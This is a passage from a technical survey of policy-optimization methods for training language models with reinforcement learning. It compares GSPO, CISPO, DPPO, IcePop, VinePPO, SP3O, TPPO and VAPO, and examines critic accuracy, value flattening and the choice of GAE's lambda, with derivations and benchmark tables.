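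PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token by its own ratio. This has low variance, but as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, it is biased. One reason is that a token's own ratio ignores how much more or less likely the preceding text has become. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows when the shortcut is acceptable. Write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If the changes are small enough that their products hardly matter, then

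$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

and the gradient of the right-hand side, multiplied by the reward, is REINFORCE with token-level weights. For 1,000 tokens with $\delta_t=0.0001$, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation 1.1. With $\delta_t=0.01$, the product is 21,000 and the approximation 11. Qi and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such an approximation that grows roughly with the square of the response's length. For the same maximum change at any one token, the bound is about 280 times as large for 1,000 tokens as for 60.

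### GSPO: one ratio per response

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), keeps GRPO's advantages but uses one ratio for the whole response. To stop it from exploding, they take the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

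A response with a ratio of 1.01 at every token now has $s=1.01$, whatever its length. GSPO puts $s$ into PPO's clipped objective, so it keeps or drops the whole response. Averaging over many tokens cancels most of the changes in their ratios, so the clipping range is very narrow. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. The next table converts this range back into probabilities of whole responses.

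| Response length | Full ratio at 1.01 per token | GSPO ratio at 1.01 per token | Full ratio at GSPO's lower limit | Full ratio at GSPO's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.7 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 tokens | 21,000 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 tokens | about $10^{43}$ | 1.01 | 0.05 | 55 |

A good response of 1,000 tokens can become 1.5 times as likely before GSPO stops reinforcing it, while one of 10,000 tokens can become 55 times as likely. A change in a single token can also exceed the limit. If one token in a good 1,000-token response triples in probability and the others stay the same, $s$ is about 1.0011, and GSPO drops all 1,000 tokens from the update.

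Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO by training a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with four gradient steps per batch. GSPO reached higher training rewards and better results in competition mathematics and programming with the same compute. GRPO trained properly only with Routing Replay, a technique that records which experts the old policy used and makes the new policy use the same ones when computing the ratios. GSPO trained stably without it. Zheng and colleagues explain that a change of experts can sharply change the probabilities of individual tokens while the probability of the whole response changes little.

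GSPO's developers tuned GRPO's clipping range and gave it Routing Replay, so they did not obviously neglect the baseline. But the evidence consists of training curves from the company that developed GSPO, and the theoretical case against GRPO is weaker than the curves. They argue that a token ratio cannot correct the distribution because it is computed from a single sampled token, but GSPO's ratio is also computed from a single sampled response. GSPO's ratio is not a proper correction either, since it gives a weight of 1.01 in the example above, where the correct weight is 21,000. *VESPO* (2026) makes the same objection, that normalizing by length biases the estimate.

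GSPO's ratio reweights responses very little, because the weights of the responses it keeps are nearly all close to 1. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether the weights matter by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with and without them, using the same clipping rule in both runs. The learning curves mostly overlapped. In practice, GSPO is close to REINFORCE applied to the responses whose probabilities have not changed too much, and PPO's ratio serves mainly to filter out the rest.

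GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, which suggests that many of the tokens GRPO kept were of little use. GSPO still has the length bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO, because differentiating the geometric mean brings back a factor of $1/|y|$.

### Which tokens the clip removes

Clipping the ratio especially limits how much probability rare tokens can gain. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO links this to *entropy collapse*, in which the policy soon writes nearly identical responses to a prompt. It raises the upper limit to 1.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.8, because reducing the lower limit could push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

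DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and added its techniques one at a time. The higher limit kept the responses more varied but raised the AIME 2024 score only from 36 to 38, while all the techniques together raised it from 30 to 50. The largest step, from 42 to 50, came from discarding groups of responses that all received the same reward.

MiniMax found DAPO's higher limit less effective in its own runs, which also made 16 updates per batch. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, but the base model rarely used them. Their ratios rose sharply after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the remaining ones. MiniMax's alternative, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), limits the weight but never drops the token:

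$$\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon)\;\hat A\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

CISPO is REINFORCE with capped token-level importance weights. The cap adds some bias but prevents a few tokens from dominating the batch. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps.

Qi and colleagues agree that ratio clipping restricts rare tokens too much, but think it also restricts common ones too little. If a token falls from probability 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which PPO's usual limits allow, even though almost a fifth of the total probability has moved to other tokens. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), limits how far the distribution over next tokens can shift. Its simplest version compares the absolute change in the sampled token's probability with a threshold. The table applies the rules to two tokens, with a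 CISPO cap of 2 and a DPPO threshold of 0.15 chosen for illustration.

| Method | Token in a good response, 0.01 → 0.03 | Token in a bad response, 0.99 → 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | Dropped | Kept, weight 0.81 |
| DAPO, limits 0.8 and 1.28 | Dropped | Kept, weight 0.81 |
| CISPO, cap 2 | Kept, weight 2 | Kept, weight 0.81 |
| DPPO, threshold 0.15 | Kept, weight 3 | Dropped |

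Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve at least sometimes, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but CISPO and plain REINFORCE with importance weights improved at first and then collapsed, as the gap grew between the probabilities computed by the sampling software and the training software.

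To find the cause, the researchers took the plain version and blocked only updates on bad responses where a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates, yet blocking them was enough to stabilize training. Because such a small share of updates can destabilize a run, the low clipping rate in the Cohere experiments is weaker evidence against clipping than it seemed.

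MiniMax nevertheless trained a very large model with CISPO. It corrected the numerical mismatch, which may partly explain the different outcome, because Qi and colleagues' runs collapsed as that mismatch grew. MiniMax still saw some instability when it allowed longer responses. The later parts of some responses became garbled, and it lowered CISPO's cap as one of several remedies.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, but Qi and colleagues also compared DPPO with GRPO on two preference datasets, using a learned reward model. DPPO's reward rose faster and ended higher with both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. A higher learned reward could partly reflect over-optimization, but the Qwen model trained with DPPO also won 80.9% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for length. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes PPO, DAPO and DPPO as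 members of one family that measure policy change differently. In its experiments, training was highly sensitive to the choice of measure.

### Masking numerical mismatch

Inclusion AI's IcePop treats numerical mismatch separately from the drift caused by updates. For each token, it divides the probability computed by the training software by the one from the sampling software, using the same weights for both. If this ratio is between 0.5 and 5, IcePop multiplies the token's gradient by it. Otherwise, it drops the token. GRPO's clipping then handles the drift from updates.

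On a 16.8-billion-parameter model, IcePop scored about a relative 6% higher on AIME 2025 than a method that caps extreme weights instead of dropping the tokens. On Ring-1T, the gradients and the mismatch both grew rapidly under GRPO, and IcePop largely contained them. Inclusion AI used IcePop only for the reasoning stage. It used ordinary GRPO for the later stage, which trained the model on human preferences and general tasks with responses of up to 32,768 tokens.

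Qi and colleagues' results raise a doubt about this division of labour. They found that the limit on policy change has to be measured from the probabilities that the sampling software recorded. A previously stable version of DPPO collapsed when they instead used probabilities recomputed by the training software, as IcePop's clipping does. That version lacked IcePop's mask, however, so IcePop might not fail in the same way.

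### What open developers report using

*GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI's report on a model, describes reasoning training with GRPO and IcePop. Zhipu also removed one source of mismatch between sampling and training. The model attends to only 2,048 selected earlier tokens at a time, and the sampling and training software could select different ones. Storing every selection would have taken too much memory, so Zhipu switched to a selection procedure that always gives the same result for the same input. It also froze the part of the network that ranks the tokens.

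GSPO also remains in use. *Glasseek* (2026), an open recipe for training search agents, bases its objective on it. Qwen used GSPO for the Instruct, Coder and Thinking versions of Qwen3 in 2025, and MiniMax used CISPO for M1 the same year, but neither account establishes what these companies use for their current models. The published recipes share a group baseline and some rule for excluding or limiting stale samples, but not all of them omit the critic. Zhipu trained GLM-5.2, a later model in its series, with one.

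## VinePPO: is credit assignment useless, or is the critic inaccurate?

Critic-free methods matched or beat PPO in most of the comparisons so far. This could be because credit assignment within a response is not worth the effort when the only reward comes at the end, or because it is valuable but PPO's critic is too inaccurate to provide it. Removing the critic cannot distinguish between these explanations, because performance would suffer little in either case. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the rest of PPO and replaces the critic's predictions with more accurate ones.

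### Measuring values by sampling

The value of a physical robot's state is hard to measure because someone would have to put the robot back in the same position repeatedly. A language model's state is only text, so the policy can continue the same partial response as many times as the trainer likes. TRPO, PPO's predecessor, had a "vine" variant that did this in simulators that allow resets.

VinePPO works as follows:

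1. The policy writes a complete solution, and a program splits it into reasoning steps. For GSM8K the program splits at line breaks. For MATH it also splits at punctuation outside formulas, and it looks for equals signs where a step would exceed 100 characters.
2. At each boundary between steps, the policy reads the question and the solution so far and writes $K$ new endings. The main experiments used $K=9$.
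3. A checker gives each ending a reward of 1 or 0, and the average is the estimated value of that state, $\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k$.
4. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage.
5. PPO's clipped objective updates the policy on the original solution. The extra endings serve only to estimate values.

In one of the paper's examples, the question defines $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model wrote that it needed $f(x)$ at $x=4$, when it should have looked for the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ equal to 4. That step received an advantage of −0.6. The later steps followed from the mistake and received 0 because the solution had already gone wrong. GRPO or RLOO would have penalized every step equally.

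In GAE's terms, VinePPO uses $\lambda=0$, the setting that did worst in *Back to Basics*. Unlike a critic's errors, sampling errors average out, so VinePPO's gradient is unbiased even with $K=1$, though it can still be noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, nine endings give an estimate with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/9}\approx0.17$, and the difference between two of these estimates has a standard deviation of 0.24. Sampling noise could therefore account for much of another of the paper's examples, in which two routine steps in adding fractions received advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, although neither was a real mistake or insight.

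### VinePPO against PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on worked solutions to GSM8K or MATH, then trained them with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Every method learned from 64 responses per question, eight in each of eight passes over the data. The team searched widely for good PPO settings and found that $\lambda=1$ worked best. VinePPO used the same settings, although they had been chosen for PPO. For RLOO and GRPO, the team started from these settings and tuned only the KL coefficient.

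VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both datasets. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset, where PPO reached 42.8% with DeepSeekMath. With RhoMath, VinePPO's accuracy rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9. VinePPO was also more accurate than PPO at the same KL divergence from the reference model, so its higher accuracy did not come simply from moving the policy further. Most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, and VinePPO leaves steps with zero advantage out of the loss.

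The extra endings make each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to reach PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per training step, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per training step, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9x | 2.8x |
| Reduction in time to reach PPO's best accuracy | 3.0x | 1.51x |

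The figures for DeepSeekMath are consistent, since $2.8\times312/583\approx1.5$. For RhoMath, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.9, so the reported 3.0 is plausible only if VinePPO's early steps were much faster than its average. Either way, VinePPO saved time and needed no memory for a critic.

These results are good evidence against the view that credit assignment is useless in mathematics, but they don't fully isolate its effect. The count of 64 responses per question excludes the endings that VinePPO samples to estimate values. A ten-step solution needs 90 endings, which together contain roughly 50 times as many tokens as the solution. RLOO and GRPO used groups of eight responses per question throughout. Much larger groups, with the same compute as VinePPO's endings, might have narrowed the gap.

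VinePPO also differs from this version of PPO in two ways. Its values are more accurate, and it bootstraps from them, whereas PPO at $\lambda=1$ uses the critic only as a baseline. In the earlier two-token example, even an exact critic leaves the noise in the first token's advantage unless the method bootstraps.

The larger obstacle is that sampling takes much more compute as solutions get longer. Solutions in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. If a solution doubles in length and its steps stay the same size, it has twice as many step boundaries and the endings sampled from them are twice as long on average, so sampling takes four times as many tokens. A critic predicts the value at every token in a single pass through the network, which makes an accurate critic far more attractive for long reasoning.

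### How accurate are PPO's critics?

To test PPO's critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each intermediate state and treated the average reward as the true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, the critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%, while VinePPO's nine-sample estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time.

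The critic did worse at comparing alternatives. The researchers sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For much of training, its accuracy was little better than the 20% expected from random guessing. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that early steps resemble ones in the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, whereas later steps are more varied. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) also used 256 continuations per state and found that a PPO critic's error generally increased as the response went on.

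The same critic appeared accurate by a standard measure, since its predictions explained a growing share of the variation in true values. But much of that variation can come from differences between questions. A critic that predicts 0.9 at every step of an easy question and 0.1 at every step of a hard one explains much of the variation, but its predictions don't show which step of either solution helped.

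Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found that critics do come close to predicting one number per question. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its responses, and compared both the critic and GRPO's group mean with values estimated from 20 continuations. Across about 5,000 partial solutions to mathematics problems, the average absolute errors were:

| Estimate of the value | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
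|---|---|---|
| Critic, on problems it had not trained on | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic, on problems it had trained on | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Mean reward of 40 responses (no λ) | 0.164 | 0.164 |

On new problems, the critic was not meaningfully more accurate than the group mean, even though the critic could read the partial solution and the group mean ignores it. The reference values are noisy because they use only 20 continuations, and this inflates all the errors, but Chen and colleagues also found that the critic's predictions clustered tightly around the group mean.

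They then introduced Numca, a method that groups partial solutions to the same problem that contain the same numbers so far, and uses the average final reward of each group as its value. Numca reduced the error on mathematics problems to 0.136 without extra sampling, but gave no improvement on science questions, where numbers are a poor guide to progress. Adding Numca to GRPO raised scores on five mathematics tests by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points and lowered the score on AIME by 0.9.

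A critic could misjudge how likely a response is to succeed but still notice when it goes wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TPPO* by checking whether the critic's prediction rose and fell with the true value between points in a response. In one response, the model worked correctly up to $\sin^2x=0$ and then claimed that $x=0$ was the only solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across responses, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Many true changes are so small that sampling noise can decide their sign, but noise doesn't fully explain these results. When the researchers trained critics on a fixed policy and kept only changes that were large relative to the noise, a standard critic was still right only 51% of the time.

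*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result in two sample responses. The critic's prediction did not fall where the model made an error that later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic being trained to predict the final outcome rather than the correctness of the current step. That can't be the full reason, because if an error makes failure more likely, an exact prediction of the final outcome should fall as soon as the error appears.

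A critic that predicts nearly the same value throughout a response would explain the earlier comparisons well. At $\lambda=1$, PPO subtracts that value from the reward at every token, which is almost what GRPO does with its group mean. DeepSeek found that the two methods performed similarly at this setting. At $\lambda=0.95$, a flat critic greatly weakens the learning signal for early tokens. If its prediction stays at $v$, every surprise before the last token is zero, and only the last one, $R-v$, can be nonzero. A token 100 places before the end then receives $0.95^{100}$ of it, or about 0.6%.

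### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, named this problem *value flattening* and studied its causes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and estimated true values at regular intervals in 64 responses by sampling 128 to 256 continuations of each partial response. The true values often jumped between neighbouring points, while most changes in the critic's predictions were close to zero. During training, the critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. Some of these researchers also worked on TPPO, so the two papers' measurements are not fully independent.

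They saw the same flattening outside language, in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid and tries to avoid holes. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's value estimates across the grid became smoother and less accurate.

Part of their explanation comes from the critic's loss. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and one reward at the end, the target at every token is the same number $R$. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ its average over the response. Then $v_t-R=(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R)$, and squaring and averaging over the $T$ tokens gives

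$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2+\frac{2(\bar v-R)}{T}\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)$$

The last sum is zero because deviations from an average cancel. The loss is therefore the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions within the response. Suppose a response has two tokens, the critic predicts 0.2 and 0.8, and the reward is 1. The loss is $(0.64+0.04)/2=0.34$, which splits into $0.25$ for the average prediction of 0.5 and $0.09$ for the variance. A critic that predicted 0.5 both times would have a loss of 0.25, so on this one response the loss penalizes the critic for changing its prediction.

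But the penalty does not make flat predictions optimal. Over many continuations from a state with true value $q$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-R)^2\big]=(v-q)^2+\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

which is smallest at $v=q$. As Wang and colleagues also point out, sharing one reward across a response does not mean that its states have equal values. In the two-token example from the InstructGPT section, a critic that always predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25, while the exact critic has 0.17. The exact critic does pay the variance penalty, but its average prediction fits the rewards better, which more than makes up for it.

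The problem therefore comes from learning with limited data. A policy almost never writes the same long partial response twice, so the critic usually gets one outcome for each state and has to generalize from similar states. Neighbouring states differ by only one token, and Li, Yan and colleagues found that they produce similar gradients, so a response of 5,000 tokens mostly repeats one update thousands of times. These updates move all the critic's predictions for the response towards the same 0 or 1 and provide little information about where the chance of success changed.

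### Training the critic at three positions

Their remedy, SP3O, still uses the critic's predictions at every token but trains the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens have a fourth position at 95%. The policy's objective and the reward stay the same. These are the average accuracies on seven mathematics tests and six tests of general reasoning:

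| Model and tests | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 18.0 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, general reasoning | 19.3 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 23.6 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, general reasoning | 38.2 | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

SP3O has the best average in every row, but not the best score on every test. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.4 with SP3O, 48.8 with PPO and 52.1 with GRPO. SP3O's gains over PPO are also much larger for the smaller model, where PPO trailed GRPO and may have been easier to improve.

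It is less clear that SP3O works for the reasons its designers give. The critic's squared error fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through the response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, but they had trained the critic at those same positions. Training at three, four or eight positions worked well, while 16 or 64 brought the results back towards ordinary PPO, as their explanation predicts. But three randomly placed positions gave an accuracy of 36.6% on mathematics, slightly below PPO's 37.6%. Like fixed positions, random ones limit the variance penalty to three predictions, and they lie a quarter of the response apart on average, so neither proposed cause explains why they failed.

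Covering the end of the response may matter more. Without the extra position at 95%, accuracy on mathematics was 44.1%, but the share of outputs with repetition rose from 1.1% to 18.3%. Some of SP3O's benefit may therefore come from steadier training near the end of long responses.

TPPO changes the critic's form instead of its training positions. With 0/1 rewards, $V(s_t)$ is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule says how a new token should change it:

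$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}=\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}+\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\,R=1)}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\,R=0)}$$

If success and failure are equally likely and the next token is four times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds of success become 4 to 1 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. TPPO's critic outputs one number per position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. The critic still learns only from final outcomes, so its numbers may not match the true ratios.

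With the policy fixed, this critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Yet policies trained with TPPO had average scores 7.0 points higher than PPO's for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points higher for Qwen3-8B-Base. A two-point gain in accuracy seems too small to explain this. Perhaps the critic improved mainly on the few large changes that matter most, or its new form made training more stable in some other way. VAPO and BPCO repair the critic through its initialization and training targets.

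The gain from a better critic is also surprising for SP3O because these experiments used $\lambda=1$, where a critic's errors cause no bias. As Li, Yan and colleagues explain, a better critic can still reduce noise in a finite batch. It can also change which tokens PPO clips when the policy takes several steps on that batch.

### Credit assignment by averaging

As the two-token example showed, a method with uniform advantages can still learn which steps help, but it may need many responses. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55, so its true advantage is 0.05. With a baseline of 0.5, each response containing the step gets an advantage of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. The average over $n$ such responses has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt n$, so it takes around 400 responses for the true advantage to be twice the standard error.

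A group of eight responses cannot provide this. But the same network answers every question, and similar steps, such as checking a sign or substituting a value, occur across thousands of problems. The gradients from these similar steps point in similar directions and add up, while the errors tend to cancel. This fits VinePPO's results, where methods with uniform advantages improved the policy but learned less from the same number of responses.

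Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, propose that backpropagation also assigns credit. They begin with an idealized model in which the policy's actions are continuous and everything from the first state to the reward is differentiable. All the randomness comes from noise that doesn't depend on the weights. One can then ask how a small change in the state $s_t$ would affect the final reward $R$. The derivative $\partial R/\partial s_t$ is called a *costate*, and on average it equals the slope of the value function:

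$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_t}\,\Big|\,s_t\right]=\frac{\partial V(s_t)}{\partial s_t}$$

This follows from differentiating $V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s_t]$. Backpropagation through such a model would therefore show how to change each state to increase the expected reward, without a critic. If the policy adds noise to a predicted action, integration by parts shows that REINFORCE's gradient has the same average as the backpropagated gradient.

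Real language models choose discrete tokens, and derivatives cannot pass through that choice. The paper argues that attention offers a way around this, because later positions read the internal representations of earlier ones. It bounds the part this route misses by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t/\log|\mathcal V|}$, where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at token $t$ and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. The bound is small when the policy is almost certain of the next token, but there is little credit to assign at those tokens. The bound is weak when the policy is uncertain, as it is where the reasoning could go in different directions.

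The derivation for transformers has a more basic problem. Its recursion passes credit backwards between the final-layer representations of successive tokens. In a standard transformer, the final layer at one position feeds only the prediction at that position, and later positions attend to lower layers, so the derivative between final-layer states is zero when the sampled tokens are held fixed. The recursion does not describe how lower layers pass on credit, though one could try to rebuild the argument with them.

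Even in a corrected version, backpropagation could not identify which step in a single response led to the reward. With a uniform advantage, it computes $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the same whether the response succeeded or failed, and the reward only scales this gradient by $R-b$. Any finer credit has to come from comparing different responses, through the averaging described above. Backpropagation affects how well the policy generalizes from those comparisons, but PPO with a critic uses it too, so it does not explain why removing the critic hurts performance so little.

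Asadulaev and colleagues tested their theory on 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, an open model. The prompt contained a label from A to D, which the model had to copy, and the reward was the probability it gave to the correct label. They used the theory to score each checkpoint, multiplying an estimate of the usable gradient signal by an estimate of the remaining room for improvement, and then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 10 to 30 updates. The score had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the average improvement. But the answer is a single token, so the task doesn't test credit assignment across a response. The correlation could also come mostly from the room for improvement. When the researchers added the starting reward to the score, its correlation with the final reward was about 0.73. Some correlation is expected there because the final reward includes the starting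 reward.

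## VAPO and BPCO: critics repaired for long answers

The tests of value flattening showed that a standard PPO critic predicts almost the same value throughout a response. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tried to repair the critic instead of removing it. Most of their tasks still consist of one prompt, one response and one reward. A critic should add little on such tasks if the bandit argument is right.

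### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) used ordinary PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. The model had first learned from a few dozen examples to write out its reasoning. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Soon after PPO training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME questions fell. The team found two faults in the critic.

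One problem was that the critic began as a copy of a reward model, as it did in InstructGPT. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give lower scores to text that stops early. As a critic, it therefore predicts more reward with each new token, even if the answer is no closer to being right. GAE counts each rise as a positive temporal-difference error. With $\lambda=0.95$, a steady rise of 0.001 per token adds about 0.02 to an early token's advantage and nothing to the last token's. Yuan and colleagues observed this bias toward early tokens and attributed the shorter responses to it. The collapse disappeared when they trained the critic before the policy, which supports their explanation.

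The other fault was the fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. A token 1,000 places before the end receives the final surprise (the reward minus the critic's last prediction) with a weight of only

$$0.95^{1000}\approx 5\times10^{-23}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.99^{1000}\approx 4\times10^{-5}$$

This would be harmless if the critic were exact, because its predictions would change at the right tokens. But PPO code usually computes the critic's training target as $\hat A_t+V(s_t)$, with the same $\lambda$. For early tokens, this target consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions, so the critic learns very little from the actual reward.

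### Separate values of λ for critic and policy

Yuan and colleagues call their repaired method Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They first freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the critic on the actual rewards. When policy training starts, they use *decoupled GAE*, with $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. The critic can do without bootstrapping because regression averages out noise in its targets, but the policy gradient is more sensitive to noise.

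They argue that this combination adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation shows only that the baseline $V(s_t)$ adds none. When $\lambda<1$, the advantage also includes the critic's predictions for later states, and errors in those predictions can bias the gradient.

In runs with an 8,000-token limit, the methods answered these percentages of AIME questions correctly:

| Method | λ for the critic's targets | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
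|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8 |

With $\lambda=1$ for both the policy and the critic, VC-PPO used the critic only as a baseline and did worse than GRPO. It beat GRPO only when the policy bootstrapped, with $\lambda$ at 0.95 or 0.99. Ahmadian and colleagues and DeepSeek had instead found that PPO did best without bootstrapping.

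With a 16,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%, a difference of about three of the test's 30 questions. Their scores on science questions and programming problems differed by less than a point. Most of the training data was mathematics.

Critic pretraining also adds a setting to tune, the number of pretraining steps. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 30.1% with 100 steps of critic pretraining, but 20.6% with 50 steps and 25.1% with 150.

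### VAPO: a λ that depends on length

A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long responses differently. At 0.95, the final surprise reaches back about 20 tokens, which covers much of a 60-token answer and almost none of a 10,000-token one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, also from ByteDance, make this reach a fixed share $\alpha$ of the response length $L$. GAE's weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so they set

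$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha L\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final surprise then has a weight of about $\big(1-\tfrac{1}{\alpha L}\big)^{L}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, regardless of the response's length. The table compares this *length-adaptive* rule with fixed values.

| Rule for λ | Weight at the first of 100 tokens | Of 1,000 tokens | Of 10,000 tokens |
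|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 0.006 | $5\times10^{-23}$ | $2\times10^{-223}$ |
| Fixed at 0.99 | 0.37 | $4\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-44}$ |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.05 | $2\times10^{-10}$ | $2\times10^{-9}$ | $2\times10^{-9}$ |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

VAPO uses $\alpha=0.05$, so the final reward still directly affects mainly the last 5% of a response, or roughly 500 tokens out of 10,000. For earlier tokens, the policy learns almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions. For responses under 400 tokens, VAPO bootstraps more than ordinary PPO does.

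VAPO also includes critic pretraining and decoupled GAE. From DAPO it takes the higher clipping limit and a loss that weights every token in the batch equally. It adds an imitation loss, which trains the policy directly on its own correct responses, and samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts instead of one response to each of 8,192. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and removed each change in turn:

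| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53 |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54 |
| VAPO without groups of 16 | 55 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe with GRPO | 47 |

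Removing any one of the three critic repairs lowered VAPO's score by at least 15 points. VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many gradient steps, and its score peaked at 60 or 61 in all three repeated runs.

The 10-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics in general. Yue and colleagues took the DAPO and GRPO scores from earlier reports. VAPO also uses an imitation loss that DAPO lacks, and without it VAPO scored 54, only about one AIME question ahead of DAPO. VAPO's critic didn't reduce sampling either, since VAPO did best with 16 responses per prompt.

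### Open-Reasoner-Zero: PPO with no bootstrapping

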